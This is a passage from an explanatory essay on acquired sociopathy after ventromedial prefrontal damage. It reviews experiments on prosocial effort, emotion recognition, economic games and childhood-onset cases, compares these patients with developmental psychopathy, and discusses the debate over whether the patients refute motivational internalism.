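Giving money away leaves the giver with less, so the patients' low donations could mean that they wanted money more than other people did, rather than that they cared less about their partners. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities by having people work for rewards. Their study was also much larger, with 25 vmPFC patients, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

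On each turn, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip for two to ten credits. The squeeze required 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum strength. They earned the credits, which became real money, for themselves on half the turns and for an anonymous participant on the other half. Helping this person took effort but did not reduce their own earnings.

The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as both comparison groups did, but for the other person they earned 27 per cent less than healthy people and 24 per cent less than patients with damage elsewhere. They chose to work for the other person less often, and when they did, they more often failed to squeeze hard enough. They failed on about 13 per cent of attempts for the other person and 5 per cent for themselves, compared with about 3 and 2 per cent for healthy people. Lockwood and colleagues call this pattern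 "superficial prosociality", meaning that the patients sometimes agreed to help but did not put in enough effort.

The researchers also estimated how quickly effort reduced the value of a reward. Their best model was *value = reward − K × effort²*, where a larger K means that effort reduces the value more. Everyone had a larger K when working for the other person than when working for themselves. The vmPFC patients' K for the other person was about twice that of the patients with damage elsewhere, but the two groups had almost the same K when working for themselves.

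These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients are equally unmotivated about everything. They also weaken any conclusion from the card decks that the patients' concern for others is intact. A patient may be willing to think about a child's feelings for a few seconds but unwilling to exert himself for a stranger. Neither team gave both tasks to the same people, so neither could check whether the same patients show both tendencies.

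The group average hides differences between patients. Those with damage on the inner surface of the vmPFC tended to work less for the other person and more for themselves, while those with damage further to the side were relatively more willing to work for the other person. In a separate experiment that Messimeris and colleagues describe, vmPFC patients were more likely than comparison patients to contribute to a common pot of money, so damage to the region doesn't make everyone more selfish in every setting.

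### What else might have failed?

Damasio would attribute these failures to missing emotional signals. But researchers have proposed other causes, which lead to different predictions about when a patient will behave badly.

According to the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, the orbitofrontal cortex corrects what a person has learned about rewards and punishments when these change. As Blair and Cipolotti report, Rolls and colleagues tested this in 1994 by teaching patients to touch one image on a screen for a reward and avoid another that brought punishment. Then they switched the two without warning. Patients with orbitofrontal damage made more mistakes after the switch than patients with damage elsewhere. Carers also tended to describe the most disinhibited or inappropriate behaviour in the patients who did worst.

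A patient with this problem might still care about the consequences of his actions but rely on outdated expectations. He might keep telling a joke after it has begun to annoy people. If so, he should behave well in a stable setting and get into trouble after a change. Messimeris and colleagues found that most studies support the learning part of this prediction. The patients generally learn fixed links between objects and rewards but have trouble when the links change. Even after eating as much of a food as they wanted, patients still tended to choose images associated with it. But difficulty with change can't easily explain why Lockwood's patients worked less for another person, because the relation between effort and reward never reversed.

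Another theory is that the vmPFC assigns values to options on a common scale, so that a person can compare things as different as an evening's rest and a friend's gratitude. In an extended version, the scale includes what happens to other people. Damage should then make a patient's preferences less stable and his choices less sensitive to other people's gains and losses.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Some patients prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but these effects are small and don't appear in every study. In one experiment, the patients' preferences varied from one occasion to the next but weren't circular. The evidence on other people's outcomes is stronger, because the money games and the handgrip task both fit the prediction. The theory might also explain why Elliot chose a disreputable business partner. According to Messimeris and colleagues, vmPFC patients are less reluctant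 than others to deal with people described as socially deviant, and they have trouble revising their opinion of someone based on how that person behaves.

If the patients had a general problem with value, however, they should also have worked less for themselves. A defender of the theory could reply that different parts of the vmPFC handle different values, and Lockwood's results give this some support. But the more the theory is limited to other people's outcomes, the less it competes with the claim that the patients have stopped caring, because giving little weight to another person's welfare when choosing is one way of not caring about it.

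Blair and Cipolotti suggest instead that the problem lies in the patients' response to social signals. Healthy people learn which acts make others angry or disgusted, and expecting such a reaction holds them back. A patient who doesn't recognise or anticipate the reaction loses this restraint, even if he knows the formal rules. On this account, he would be rude or aggressive around other people but might play cards sensibly. The account does little to explain behaviour in the handgrip task, where the other person was anonymous and showed no emotion.

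### J.S. plays cards well and behaves badly

Blair and Cipolotti developed their account from tests of J.S. in 1997, when he was 56. They compared him with several groups and with C.L.A., a patient who also had severe problems with planning and control but did not behave antisocially.

On a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, J.S. took 76 of his 100 cards from the good decks, a normal result, while C.L.A. took 95 from the bad decks. In a second game with a single deck, rewards gradually became rarer, so it made sense to stop. J.S. stopped after 15 cards. He therefore had no obvious difficulty changing his behaviour when rewards changed, contrary to what Rolls's theory would predict.

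J.S. did much worse than C.L.A. at naming the emotions in photographs of faces, scoring 9 for anger and 4 for disgust, while C.L.A. scored 15 and 20. J.S.'s skin responses to angry and disgusted faces were weak, though he responded normally to a loud clap and to his own name. He could tell men's faces from women's and match photographs of the same person, so he did not have a general problem with faces.

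The difficulty extended to written stories. J.S. usually recognised when a character would be happy or sad, but he named the right emotion in only one of nine stories about fear, and in none of the ten about anger or the 20 about embarrassment. In the anger and embarrassment stories, he said the characters would feel nothing or be confused. He was much better at following people's thoughts than some of their feelings. He scored 24 out of 24 on questions about why people in other stories acted as they did, and many of these questions required him to work out what they believed or intended.

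When asked directly, J.S. knew that ordinary offences such as hitting someone or talking in class were not allowed. But when he had to judge behaviour as a story unfolded, he recognised only one of 11 breaches of social norms, while healthy people recognised about ten. In one story, a man checks the nappy of a baby whose mother doesn't know him. No formal rule forbids this, but most people can imagine how the mother would react. J.S. apparently either could not imagine her reaction or could not use it to judge the man's behaviour.

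A second set of stories included more extreme behaviour, such as violence and public nudity. J.S. recognised eight of 20 breaches, while healthy people recognised between 16 and 19. Some of these acts also break rules he seemed to know, so missing anger can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps he could recall a rule when someone asked about it but often failed to notice when it applied.

J.S.'s weak skin responses to faces fit the somatic marker hypothesis, but his good card play does not, because Damasio and his colleagues treated poor play as a sign of missing markers. C.L.A. is a further problem for the hypothesis because he played very badly but did not become antisocial. Together, the two cases suggest that whatever impairs play in the card game is neither necessary nor sufficient for antisocial behaviour.

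Inattention doesn't explain J.S.'s weak responses either. Damasio's patients had responded to emotional pictures when they had to describe them, but J.S. responded weakly even while naming an expression or saying how much he liked a picture.

Blair and Cipolotti do not report skin responses during the card game, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that J.S. may have had normal warning signals when he was about to take a bad card. That would preserve the link between markers and gambling, but the hypothesis could then explain his violence only if social markers can fail separately.

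His injuries also make him an imperfect test of what the vmPFC does. Scans showed damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and to the left temporal lobe, almost certainly including the amygdala. Damage there could have contributed to his trouble with emotional expressions. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* also links the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to judging social interactions from nonverbal cues, so trouble with social signals need not come from vmPFC damage alone.

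Blair and Cipolotti do not claim that their account covers every patient. They think EVR's bankruptcy probably had more to do with planning or decision-making than with other people's anger. Trouble with social signals also cannot fully explain the small offers in Beadle's experiment, because nearly all the patients had recognised that the man's situation was sad. Acquired sociopathy may be a name for several problems that lead to similar conduct.

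### Which kinds of caring are impaired?

If caring means a pattern of action, it is clearly impaired in these patients, both in their family lives and in experiments where helping another person requires some sacrifice. The causes probably differ between patients, and an act that looks indifferent may happen because the patient misread a face or followed an outdated habit.

If caring means having a motive, the loss is selective. Lockwood's patients were less motivated to help a stranger but no less motivated to earn for themselves. They still had some motive to help, because they did some work for the stranger and did more when the reward was larger, but effort outweighed that motive more easily.

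Patients with vmPFC damage often have weak bodily responses to other people's suffering. Scheffer and colleagues cite research in which such patients showed reduced arousal when looking at pictures of people in pain or discomfort. Describing a picture aloud can strengthen the response in some patients.

Felt emotion is the hardest to judge. Clinicians report that patients feel less guilt, shame and compassion, but the patients in Beadle's experiment still reported sympathy, and no measure reliably showed how much they felt. Beadle and colleagues also asked participants and their relatives to rate how readily the participants took other people's perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 28. The vmPFC patients rated themselves 18.5 on average, higher than the 14.0 their relatives gave them, while healthy people rated themselves 17.1, lower than their relatives' 20.0. Only 14 relatives took part across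 all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that patients overestimate their concern for others.

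## How does acquired sociopathy differ from developmental psychopathy?

Adults with vmPFC damage and people with developmental psychopathy may both be irresponsible, get angry quickly and feel little guilt. But the adults with vmPFC damage learned ordinary moral rules and lived by them before the damage, and afterwards few manipulate people or plan violence. People who suffered the damage as small children fall somewhere between these two groups. They tend to behave worse than patients whose damage occurred in adulthood, and several also reason about right and wrong like much younger people.

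### Similar descriptions, different histories

The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described his own patients in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). They had no apparent intellectual defect or conventional mental illness, yet they severely disregarded other people's rights and welfare. Cleckley thought they lacked the strong emotions that normally arise in serious personal and social matters, and Damasio says something very similar about Elliot.

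Koenigs (2012), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in psychopathy*, adds that both psychopaths and vmPFC patients have shown weak bodily arousal in response to emotionally charged material and trouble with reversal learning. But he notes that the patients don't typically develop the full disorder, particularly its antisocial and criminal side. The table compares the typical features after adult damage with those of developmental psychopathy, though individuals in both groups vary.

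| | Acquired sociopathy after adult damage | Developmental psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | After brain damage in a previously normal adult | Childhood or adolescence |
| Moral learning | Normal before the damage; patients can still state the rules and give reasons | Disputed |
| Planning | Poor, with indecision and unfinished projects | Few realistic long-term goals, but able to deceive people for gain |
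| Aggression | Mostly outbursts when frustrated | Both outbursts and goal-directed aggression |
| Manipulation | Not typical | A defining trait |
| Guilt | Often reduced | Lacking, as part of the definition |
| Crime | Uncommon, though some cases are serious | Common; psychopaths make up about 1 per cent of the population but 15 to 25 per cent of US prisoners |
| Brain | Destroyed tissue that a scan can show | Usually no visible damage; small average differences between groups |

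The way researchers choose participants exaggerates some of these contrasts. They select psychopathic participants for their personality and conduct, so that group is bound to score high on manipulation and lack of guilt. They usually select vmPFC patients for the location of the damage, and that group includes people whose conduct has hardly changed. When de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues instead selected patients for their antisocial conduct, the group included thieves, violent men and murderers.

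The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) also counts a person's history, and two of its twenty items are early behaviour problems and juvenile delinquency. A man who behaved well until a tumour operation at 35 scores zero on both, so he loses four of the 40 possible points however he behaves now. He loses more if he has no criminal record, because other items cover the variety of crimes and breaches of release conditions. A score below the customary threshold of 30 therefore doesn't prove that his present personality is unlike a psychopath's.

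### Do the patients have psychopathic traits?

Researchers at the University of Iowa measured psychopathic traits in people with acquired vmPFC damage, using the patients' own answers and ratings by people who knew them. They compared these patients with healthy people of similar background and with patients whose damage lay outside the vmPFC. On both kinds of measure, the vmPFC patients showed no significant elevation across a wide range of psychopathic traits except fearlessness, which was higher than in the healthy group.

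Many of these patients misjudge themselves, so other people's ratings are more convincing than the patients' own. Still, a moderate difference can go undetected in a small sample.

Fearlessness is one of eight traits in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 187 statements that researchers often use with people outside prison. A single elevated trait may also be due to chance. If researchers test eight unrelated traits at the usual 5 per cent threshold without correcting for the number of tests, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

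The result seems to conflict with the study by Barrash and colleagues, in which all seven patients with damage on both sides had changed markedly. But relatives reported changes such as apathy and indecision, which don't resemble the charm and manipulation associated with psychopathy. Irresponsibility and poor planning do appear in both the relatives' reports and descriptions of psychopathy, so the Iowa result also suggests that the most troubled patients are not representative of everyone with the damage.

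### The Ultimatum and Dictator games

People who differ on questionnaires might still make similar choices. *Economic decision-making in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman, 2010) compared prisoners' choices in two money games with those of vmPFC patients from earlier studies.

They suspected that only some psychopaths would resemble the patients. Many researchers distinguish "primary" psychopathy, which they attribute to an inborn deficit in emotion or attention, from "secondary" psychopathy, which they attribute to influences such as parental abuse, poverty, drug use or severe anxiety. Both kinds can score high on the PCL-R and commit similar crimes. Researchers usually distinguish them by their level of anxiety, because Cleckley considered a lack of anxiety characteristic of true psychopaths.

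The participants were 47 men from a medium-security prison in Wisconsin. Twelve scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and the researchers used an anxiety questionnaire to split them into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups of six. Another 22 scored 20 or less and served as the non-psychopathic group. The other 13 scored in between, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

In the Ultimatum Game, each man accepted or rejected 19 proposals for splitting $10. He believed they came from 19 inmates in another state, but the researchers had fixed them in advance. The low-anxiety psychopaths accepted 63 per cent of $3 offers, 17 per cent of $2 offers and 10 per cent of $1 offers. The vmPFC patients in the earlier study had accepted 62, 26 and 5 per cent. The high-anxiety psychopaths accepted unfair offers about as often as the non-psychopathic prisoners.

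Each man then made one offer in the Ultimatum Game and one in the Dictator Game, where the other player cannot reject the offer.

| Group | Accepted every Ultimatum offer | Offered an even split as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Low-anxiety psychopaths | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| High-anxiety psychopaths | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Non-psychopathic prisoners | 12 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| vmPFC patients, earlier studies | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

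The low-anxiety psychopaths resembled the patients, while the high-anxiety psychopaths resembled other prisoners. The likeness between the low-anxiety psychopaths and the patients is closer in the Ultimatum Game than in the Dictator Game, where the psychopaths gave away 25 per cent of the money on average and the patients only 9 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant, but with six people in each group, only a very large difference would have been. In the Ultimatum Game, where the other player could refuse, the psychopaths offered 52 per cent and the patients 40 per cent. Their offers fell by 27 and 31 percentage points when refusal was impossible, which suggests that both groups had been fair mainly to avoid losing the money.

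Low anxiety by itself doesn't explain the psychopaths' choices. When Koenigs and colleagues divided the non-psychopathic prisoners by anxiety in the same way, the two halves played alike. The patients' choices resembled those of the psychopaths, even though the patients were much older, with an average age of about 59, and more than half of them were women.

The study's weakness is its heavy dependence on six men. The difference in play disappeared when the researchers divided the twelve psychopaths by Factor 1, the personality part of the checklist, instead of by anxiety. Across all 47 prisoners, neither Factor 1 nor Factor 2 significantly predicted any choice in the games.

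Later evidence is mixed. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men held for sexual or severe violent offences, found no relationship between PCL-R scores and choices in these games. This doesn't contradict the earlier claim about low-anxiety psychopaths, because Koenigs and his co-authors had found no overall relationship with the two factors either. An experiment by Radke and colleagues, which *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* discusses alongside the 2010 result, challenges that claim more directly. In it, 18 offenders with psychopathy played the Ultimatum Game much as healthy people did, while 14 without psychopathy played differently. Other researchers have reported that people with psychopathic traits react less to unfairness and play to make money.

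Koenigs and colleagues think the low-anxiety psychopaths and the patients share an emotional profile, with little empathy or guilt but plenty of anger. They propose that both the lack of empathy and guilt and the anger come from a failure to pause and reflect on one's own reactions and on how one's acts affect others. On this account, someone who doesn't pause will reject an insulting offer on impulse and will also keep most of the money without considering the other player. The proposal is plausible, but two groups can make the same choice for different reasons. The researchers say that the games provide no direct evidence that vmPFC dysfunction causes primary psychopathy.

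### What brain scans of psychopaths show

Daniel Tranel, who showed Elliot the disturbing pictures in Damasio's laboratory, says the brains of typical psychopaths look entirely normal on a CT or MRI scan (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, 2014). Elliot's scan would show a hole. To find anything unusual in psychopaths' brains, researchers have to measure many of them and compare the averages.

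Studies that compare psychopaths with other people often find less grey matter in the psychopaths' prefrontal cortex. In one study that Koenigs reviews, 27 psychopathic men had thinner cortex than 32 other men in the outer part of the right prefrontal region and, to a lesser extent, in the right vmPFC. In another, 15 patients with antisocial personality disorder had less grey matter than 15 healthy people in several frontal areas, including parts of the vmPFC.

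Reduced prefrontal grey matter may have more to do with criminal convictions than with psychopathy itself. In a study of people recruited through temporary employment agencies, 16 psychopaths with convictions had less prefrontal grey matter than 23 non-psychopaths, but 13 psychopaths without convictions did not differ significantly from the non-psychopaths. Perhaps the convicted men were more impulsive or used more drugs, or an intact prefrontal cortex helps a psychopath avoid arrest.

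Nummenmaa, Lukkarinen and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, scanned 19 violent male offenders, 19 matched men and 100 other people without convictions. The offenders had lower grey matter density in the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the insula, among other places. In the unconvicted group, people with more callous and deceitful traits also tended to have lower density in these regions. The correlation in the orbitofrontal cortex had a strength of 0.22, so density accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in those traits. The offenders' average PCL-R score was 26.5, so many fell short of the usual threshold for psychopathy. Drug use and psychiatric illness also complicate research on prisoners' brains.

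The participants also watched film clips, and the offenders' orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to violence in the clips than the other men's did. Surgically removed tissue can't respond at all, so these offenders differ from vmPFC patients even in the region where both groups look abnormal. Nummenmaa and colleagues cite other studies that found weaker frontal activity in psychopaths viewing scenes that normally elicit empathy, so the response may depend on the scene.

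The main theories of what causes psychopathy don't all place the original fault in the vmPFC. Fear-based theories trace psychopathy to weak fear, and distress-based theories trace it to a weak reaction to other people's distress. Either weakness could begin in the amygdala or elsewhere and affect the vmPFC only later.

### Damage in childhood

If psychopathy comes from a vmPFC that works badly from birth, the effects of damage in early childhood should resemble it more than the effects of damage in adulthood do. Researchers have found very few cases suitable for testing this.

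In 1999 Damasio and his Iowa colleagues described two young adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. The first, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months and had seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that she hardly responded to punishment, and by 14 her behaviour was so disruptive that she entered the first of several treatment centres. She stole from her family and other children, lied constantly, attacked people, had no friends and never expressed guilt. At 18 she became pregnant, and she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

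The second was a 23-year-old man who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. His problems were mild until he finished high school, perhaps because school had structured his days. After that he lived in filth, ran up debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. He fathered a child and did nothing to support it. Like the woman, he showed no remorse.

Both patients had college-educated parents who devoted a great deal of time to them, and both had well-adjusted siblings, so a bad home is an unlikely explanation for their behavior. They had normal intelligence, but they played the Iowa Gambling Task like patients injured as adults, choosing from the risky decks without developing anticipatory skin responses.

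Unlike patients damaged as adults, the patients with early damage did badly on tests of social knowledge, including four verbal tasks that EVR had passed. They thought of few solutions to social conflicts, often overlooked the consequences of an act, and approached moral dilemmas mainly as a question of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. Their conduct was also worse than that of patients with adult damage. The Iowa team had seldom seen theft or violence in more than 25 such patients, who were usually the victims of their own bad decisions.

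Even so, neither was a typical psychopath. Their aggression appeared impulsive, and their lies and thefts were so easy to see through that the researchers called them almost childlike.

### A boy who planned his violence

The boy known as B.W. is much closer to psychopathy in this respect. Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011) describe him at 14 in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*. Part of his left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth, and he had epileptic seizures from age four. At six he began lying, stealing and fighting. He stole biscuits and sold them to other children, and later persuaded friends to take money from their parents for him.

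When B.W. was 11, he spent a week in a psychiatric hospital after saying he wanted to kill himself and was hearing the voices of God and the devil. There he bargained with staff and his parents for things that would improve his mood at home, including a mobile phone and an electric scooter. Months later he said he had never meant to harm himself and had heard no voices. After he left hospital, he set fires at home and in church, and threatened his mother with a knife. One evening his father restrained him to protect one of the other children. The next day B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His father said B.W. did it "in cold blood, without any emotion".

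His parents completed a screening questionnaire for psychopathic traits, and he scored 32, higher than 99.8 per cent of children. Three of his siblings scored 10 or 11. Boes and colleagues avoid calling a child a psychopath and say only that he shared several characteristics of psychopathy.

B.W.'s case does not isolate the effect of vmPFC damage, because surgeons who later operated on his epilepsy also found abnormal cells in the left amygdala and the nearby temporal lobe. The researchers argue that the amygdala is unlikely to be the main cause, since such cells are common in people who have this surgery and these people very rarely behave like B.W. But the combination may have mattered, because two adults with vmPFC damage of about the same size and position, and presumably a normal amygdala, had mild problems or none.

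B.W.'s moral knowledge was uneven. On dilemmas like the ones EVR answered, he reasoned mainly about avoiding trouble for himself. But he passed a test of the moral/conventional distinction, which separates acts that are wrong in themselves, such as hitting someone, from acts that are wrong because of a rule, such as talking in class. Children usually recognise early that if the teacher allowed both, talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. B.W. rated the moral offences as worse, as his siblings did, and gave the victim's pain as a reason not to punch someone. But when asked about breaking a playground swing, he mentioned only that he might get detention.

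### Would the patients break a rule for their own benefit?

In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) tested a larger group, giving moral dilemmas to eight people who had suffered vmPFC damage by the age of 16 and nine people with early damage elsewhere in the brain. They compared the answers with those that the six adult-onset patients and twelve healthy people had given in the 2007 dilemma study.

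The researchers sorted the easier dilemmas into two kinds. In the self-serving ones, a person could gain by breaking a moral rule, for instance by lying on a CV, cheating on taxes or pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. In the others, a mild wrong would help people, as when a lie protects them from physical harm.

The early-onset patients accepted the self-serving acts more often than any other group. They accepted lies that protected others about as often as everyone else did, so they apparently saw some point in helping people. Patients whose damage occurred before the age of five accepted the most self-serving acts, followed by those whose damage occurred during the school years. The adult-onset patients rarely accepted them, much like healthy people.

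The result also connects early damage with psychopathy. Ulu (2014) recounts in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* that the researchers reanalysed an earlier study of prisoners who had answered similar questions. The psychopathic prisoners were more willing than the others to break moral rules for their own benefit.

But these answers are ambiguous, because the questions again began with "Would you". A person who says he would cheat on his taxes may not know that cheating is wrong, or he may know it and be admitting that this wouldn't stop him. The first explanation is a gap in knowledge, and the second is close to "knows but does not care".

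### Does a child need emotion to learn right from wrong?

The Iowa researchers inferred that emotion may be necessary for acquiring moral knowledge but not for keeping it. Adults who lose the vmPFC can still state moral rules and argue from them, so the knowledge, once acquired, cannot depend on that region. Children who lose it early in life seem to grow up without part of the knowledge, so the region must contribute to learning. If it contributes by linking events with emotion, as Damasio holds, then a child needs that link to learn morality in the normal way.

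University of Iowa researchers illustrate how this might work with a child who grabs another child's toy. The other child cries and a parent objects. In most children, such experiences attach a bad feeling to taking things from others, and grabbing gradually becomes unattractive. A child without a working vmPFC hears the same scolding but doesn't form that association. B.W.'s parents described something similar, which they called his "cause and effect problem". He would misbehave, be punished and do the same thing again the next day.

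The effect of age in the dilemma study supports the inference, since a general effect of brain damage would not obviously be worse in people who had longer to recover. Children who lose the entire left cortex in infancy, including the areas that normally handle speech, often have language problems that are milder than the two young adults' social problems. Other brain regions can apparently take over much of language, but perhaps not this kind of social learning.

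Even so, the evidence is weak. A few patients can show that a pattern is possible, but not how often it occurs, and the known patients may be unusual. Parents take a child to a specialist because the child is in trouble, while a child with the same damage who behaves well may go unnoticed. To reduce this problem, the Iowa team looked at all seven people in their registry who had suffered focal prefrontal damage by about age five. Five had the expected profile of poor social functioning with generally normal intellect, one also had broader intellectual problems, and one had no significant impairment. The last case suggests that early damage to this region doesn't always prevent moral development, though the damage may have missed the crucial part of the prefrontal cortex.

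Some people may also appear in more than one of these studies, because Taber-Thomas and his colleagues recruited from the same Iowa registry. Direct tests of moral knowledge are even rarer. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* notes that researchers have paid little attention to assessing moral reasoning directly after such damage. That study had 15 patients aged 8 to 16, a large group for this subject.

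The man whose tumour was removed in infancy had damage only on the right side, and it extended well beyond the vmPFC. Boes and colleagues point out that early damage can also change how distant regions develop. A child who loses the vmPFC on one side may therefore grow up with an abnormal amygdala or an abnormal vmPFC on the other side, and those abnormalities might explain the missing knowledge.

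Poor moral reasoning after early vmPFC damage also doesn't show that moral learning specifically requires feeling, because the damage could have impaired reasoning in other ways. The two young adults failed a planning puzzle as well as the moral interview, and the woman kept making errors on a card-sorting test that Elliot had passed. Perhaps they had trouble learning from all kinds of feedback. Their conduct may have limited their learning too, since a girl with no friends who spends her teens in institutions has fewer chances to learn how friends treat each other.

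Finally, it isn't clear how much knowledge was missing. These patients did worst on tests of the reasons they gave or the acts they would consider. B.W. could tell moral from conventional offences and knew that a punch hurts. He may have lacked interest in other people's welfare more than information about it. Children may need early emotional learning to regard other people's pain as a reason to act, even if they can learn from words alone that hurting people is wrong.

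### What do psychopaths know about right and wrong?

James Blair, who later studied J.S., used the moral/conventional distinction in the 1990s to test whether psychopaths lack moral knowledge. He reasoned that children learn the distinction partly by reacting to victims' distress, so people who react weakly to distress should have trouble telling moral offences from conventional ones.

In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He asked them whether various acts were wrong, how bad each one was and whether it would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed it. The non-psychopathic offenders distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, as people usually do, but the psychopaths didn't. The psychopaths also mentioned victims' welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

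The men with psychopathy treated conventional offences as moral ones, wrong even when the authorities allowed them. This was unexpected, because if they saw moral rules as mere conventions, they should have said that hitting someone would be acceptable with permission. Blair suggested that the men wanted to show how well they had learned society's rules, which makes sense for people who hope to leave a secure hospital. If so, they may have known the difference between moral and conventional rules and hidden it.

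In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues changed the test to remove this incentive. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that other people had judged half of the acts to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half, so the prisoners could no longer condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some narrower features of psychopathy were related to performance. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

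The later study is much larger and deals with the obvious flaw in Blair's, but it tests something slightly different. A prisoner can do well by knowing which acts other people condemn, just as an atheist can list the sins that a church forbids. Whether that counts as moral knowledge depends on whether a person must accept a rule to know it. The vmPFC patients count as having moral knowledge if they can state rules, apply them to cases and give reasons, and by that standard many psychopaths probably have most of it. They may be weakest at giving reasons, since Blair found that they seldom mentioned the victim.

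### Which condition fits "knows but does not care"?

If Aharoni and his colleagues are right, "knowing without caring" describes developmental psychopathy better than acquired sociopathy. The phrase comes close to being literally true of a man who can pick out moral wrongs, says he would commit some of them for his own benefit and feels no guilt afterwards. It is not a close description of Elliot, who ruined his own life more than he exploited anyone else. Many patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood still express sympathy and make some effort to help a stranger, so "knows but does not act on it" is often more accurate for them.

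If Blair's original result held up, psychopaths would lack part of the moral knowledge they are supposed to have, and would no longer be a clear example of knowing without caring. Patients whose brain damage occurred in adulthood are a safer example, because relatives can describe how they lived before it. Psychopaths have no such earlier period for comparison, so nobody can show that they once had the usual concern for other people and lost it while keeping their moral knowledge.

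The word "care" is too broad to describe what either group lacks. In the ultimatum game, both the low-anxiety psychopaths and the vmPFC patients gave up money by rejecting unfair offers, apparently because they resented being treated unfairly. In the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split the money, the same psychopaths and another group of vmPFC patients usually kept most of it.

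## Do the patients show that moral judgment can fail to motivate?

Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) gives the example of a friend who asks you for a lift to the airport. If you think you ought to drive her, you will normally feel some pull towards doing it, even if you end up lying about having other plans. Internalists accept that tiredness or self-interest may override this motivation, but hold that it must be present.

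According to the rival view, externalism, you could sincerely judge that you ought to drive her and have no inclination to do so. Externalists agree that moral judgments usually move people, but they think the motivation comes from something besides the judgment, such as a desire to do the right thing, which a person might lack.

Internalists claim that moral judgment necessarily motivates, so a single person who made a sincere moral judgment and had no motivation to act on it would prove them wrong. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist and have mostly had to imagine one. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued that neurologists had already found real amoralists among patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage.

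### Roskies's argument

Roskies made her case in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). It has four steps:

1. Internalism is either too weak to be interesting or a substantive claim that evidence can test. The substantive claim is that anyone who believes it is right to act in a certain way in certain circumstances is motivated to act that way in those circumstances.
2. People with vmPFC damage make moral judgments and have normal moral beliefs.
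3. They lack the motivation to act on these judgments. Their conduct shows this, and so do their missing skin conductance responses.
4. Substantive internalism is therefore false, and the patients are "walking counterexamples" to it.

She also tried to rule out some ways of avoiding her conclusion, as Kashi (樫, 2012) explains in *脳神経科学のメタ倫理学的含意*, a Japanese paper on neuroscience and moral theory. She argued that the patients do not lack motivation in general, because they look for food when they are hungry, seem to want company and hope to make money. Their judgments about beauty and taste also survive the damage. But she admitted that they lack motivation to protect their own long-term interests.

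The patients rarely attack anyone, which might seem to show that they have some moral motivation. Roskies replied that habits from before the injury may keep them out of serious wrongdoing without any thought of right and wrong. Morality also requires many small things, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and she thought the patients regularly failed at these.

Roskies's appeal to habit weakens her own evidence. If a man can behave decently without any moral motive, his conduct is a poor guide to his motives, and he may have wanted to keep the promises he broke. According to Kashi, Roskies stated her conclusion more cautiously in later papers but did not give it up.

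### Do the patients believe what they say?

One old reply to such cases is that the person uses moral words in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. A tourist may say that wearing shoes indoors is "wrong" and mean only that the locals disapprove. Perhaps the patients likewise report what other people call wrong, without judging anything wrong themselves.

In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies argues that the patients do not give conventional moral answers just to make a good impression. People doing so would take at least as much care over their behaviour, she argues, but the patients behave inappropriately even during experiments. Their unusual answers about high-conflict dilemmas and failed attempts at harm in later studies are further evidence that they are not only repeating common opinion.

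Michael Cholbi, whose 2006 article Roskies was answering, accepted that the patients understand moral concepts and do not use moral words merely to report what others consider right or wrong, but he doubted that they believe the judgments they state. A person can reason correctly from "slavery is just" to "selling people is just" without believing either. Good moral reasoning therefore shows only that someone accepts that one claim follows from another.

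Roskies replied that knowing how moral claims are linked is not enough to answer a moral question. Someone who knows only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong cannot say whether selling people is wrong. The patients can, and they give the same answer as everyone else, so they must start from the unconditional claim that slavery is wrong. Cholbi could call this a supposition instead of a belief, but then he would have to explain how a brain injury turned a lifetime of moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

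Cholbi also argued that the patients cannot reliably report their own beliefs. vmPFC patients are bad at understanding other people, and he suggested that we attribute beliefs to ourselves by the same means as we attribute them to others. He concluded that nobody can justifiably attribute a belief to himself unless he can justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies gives Pierre de Fermat as a counterexample. Fermat knew that he believed his theorem about powers, but he would have had no grounds for thinking that anyone else believed it.

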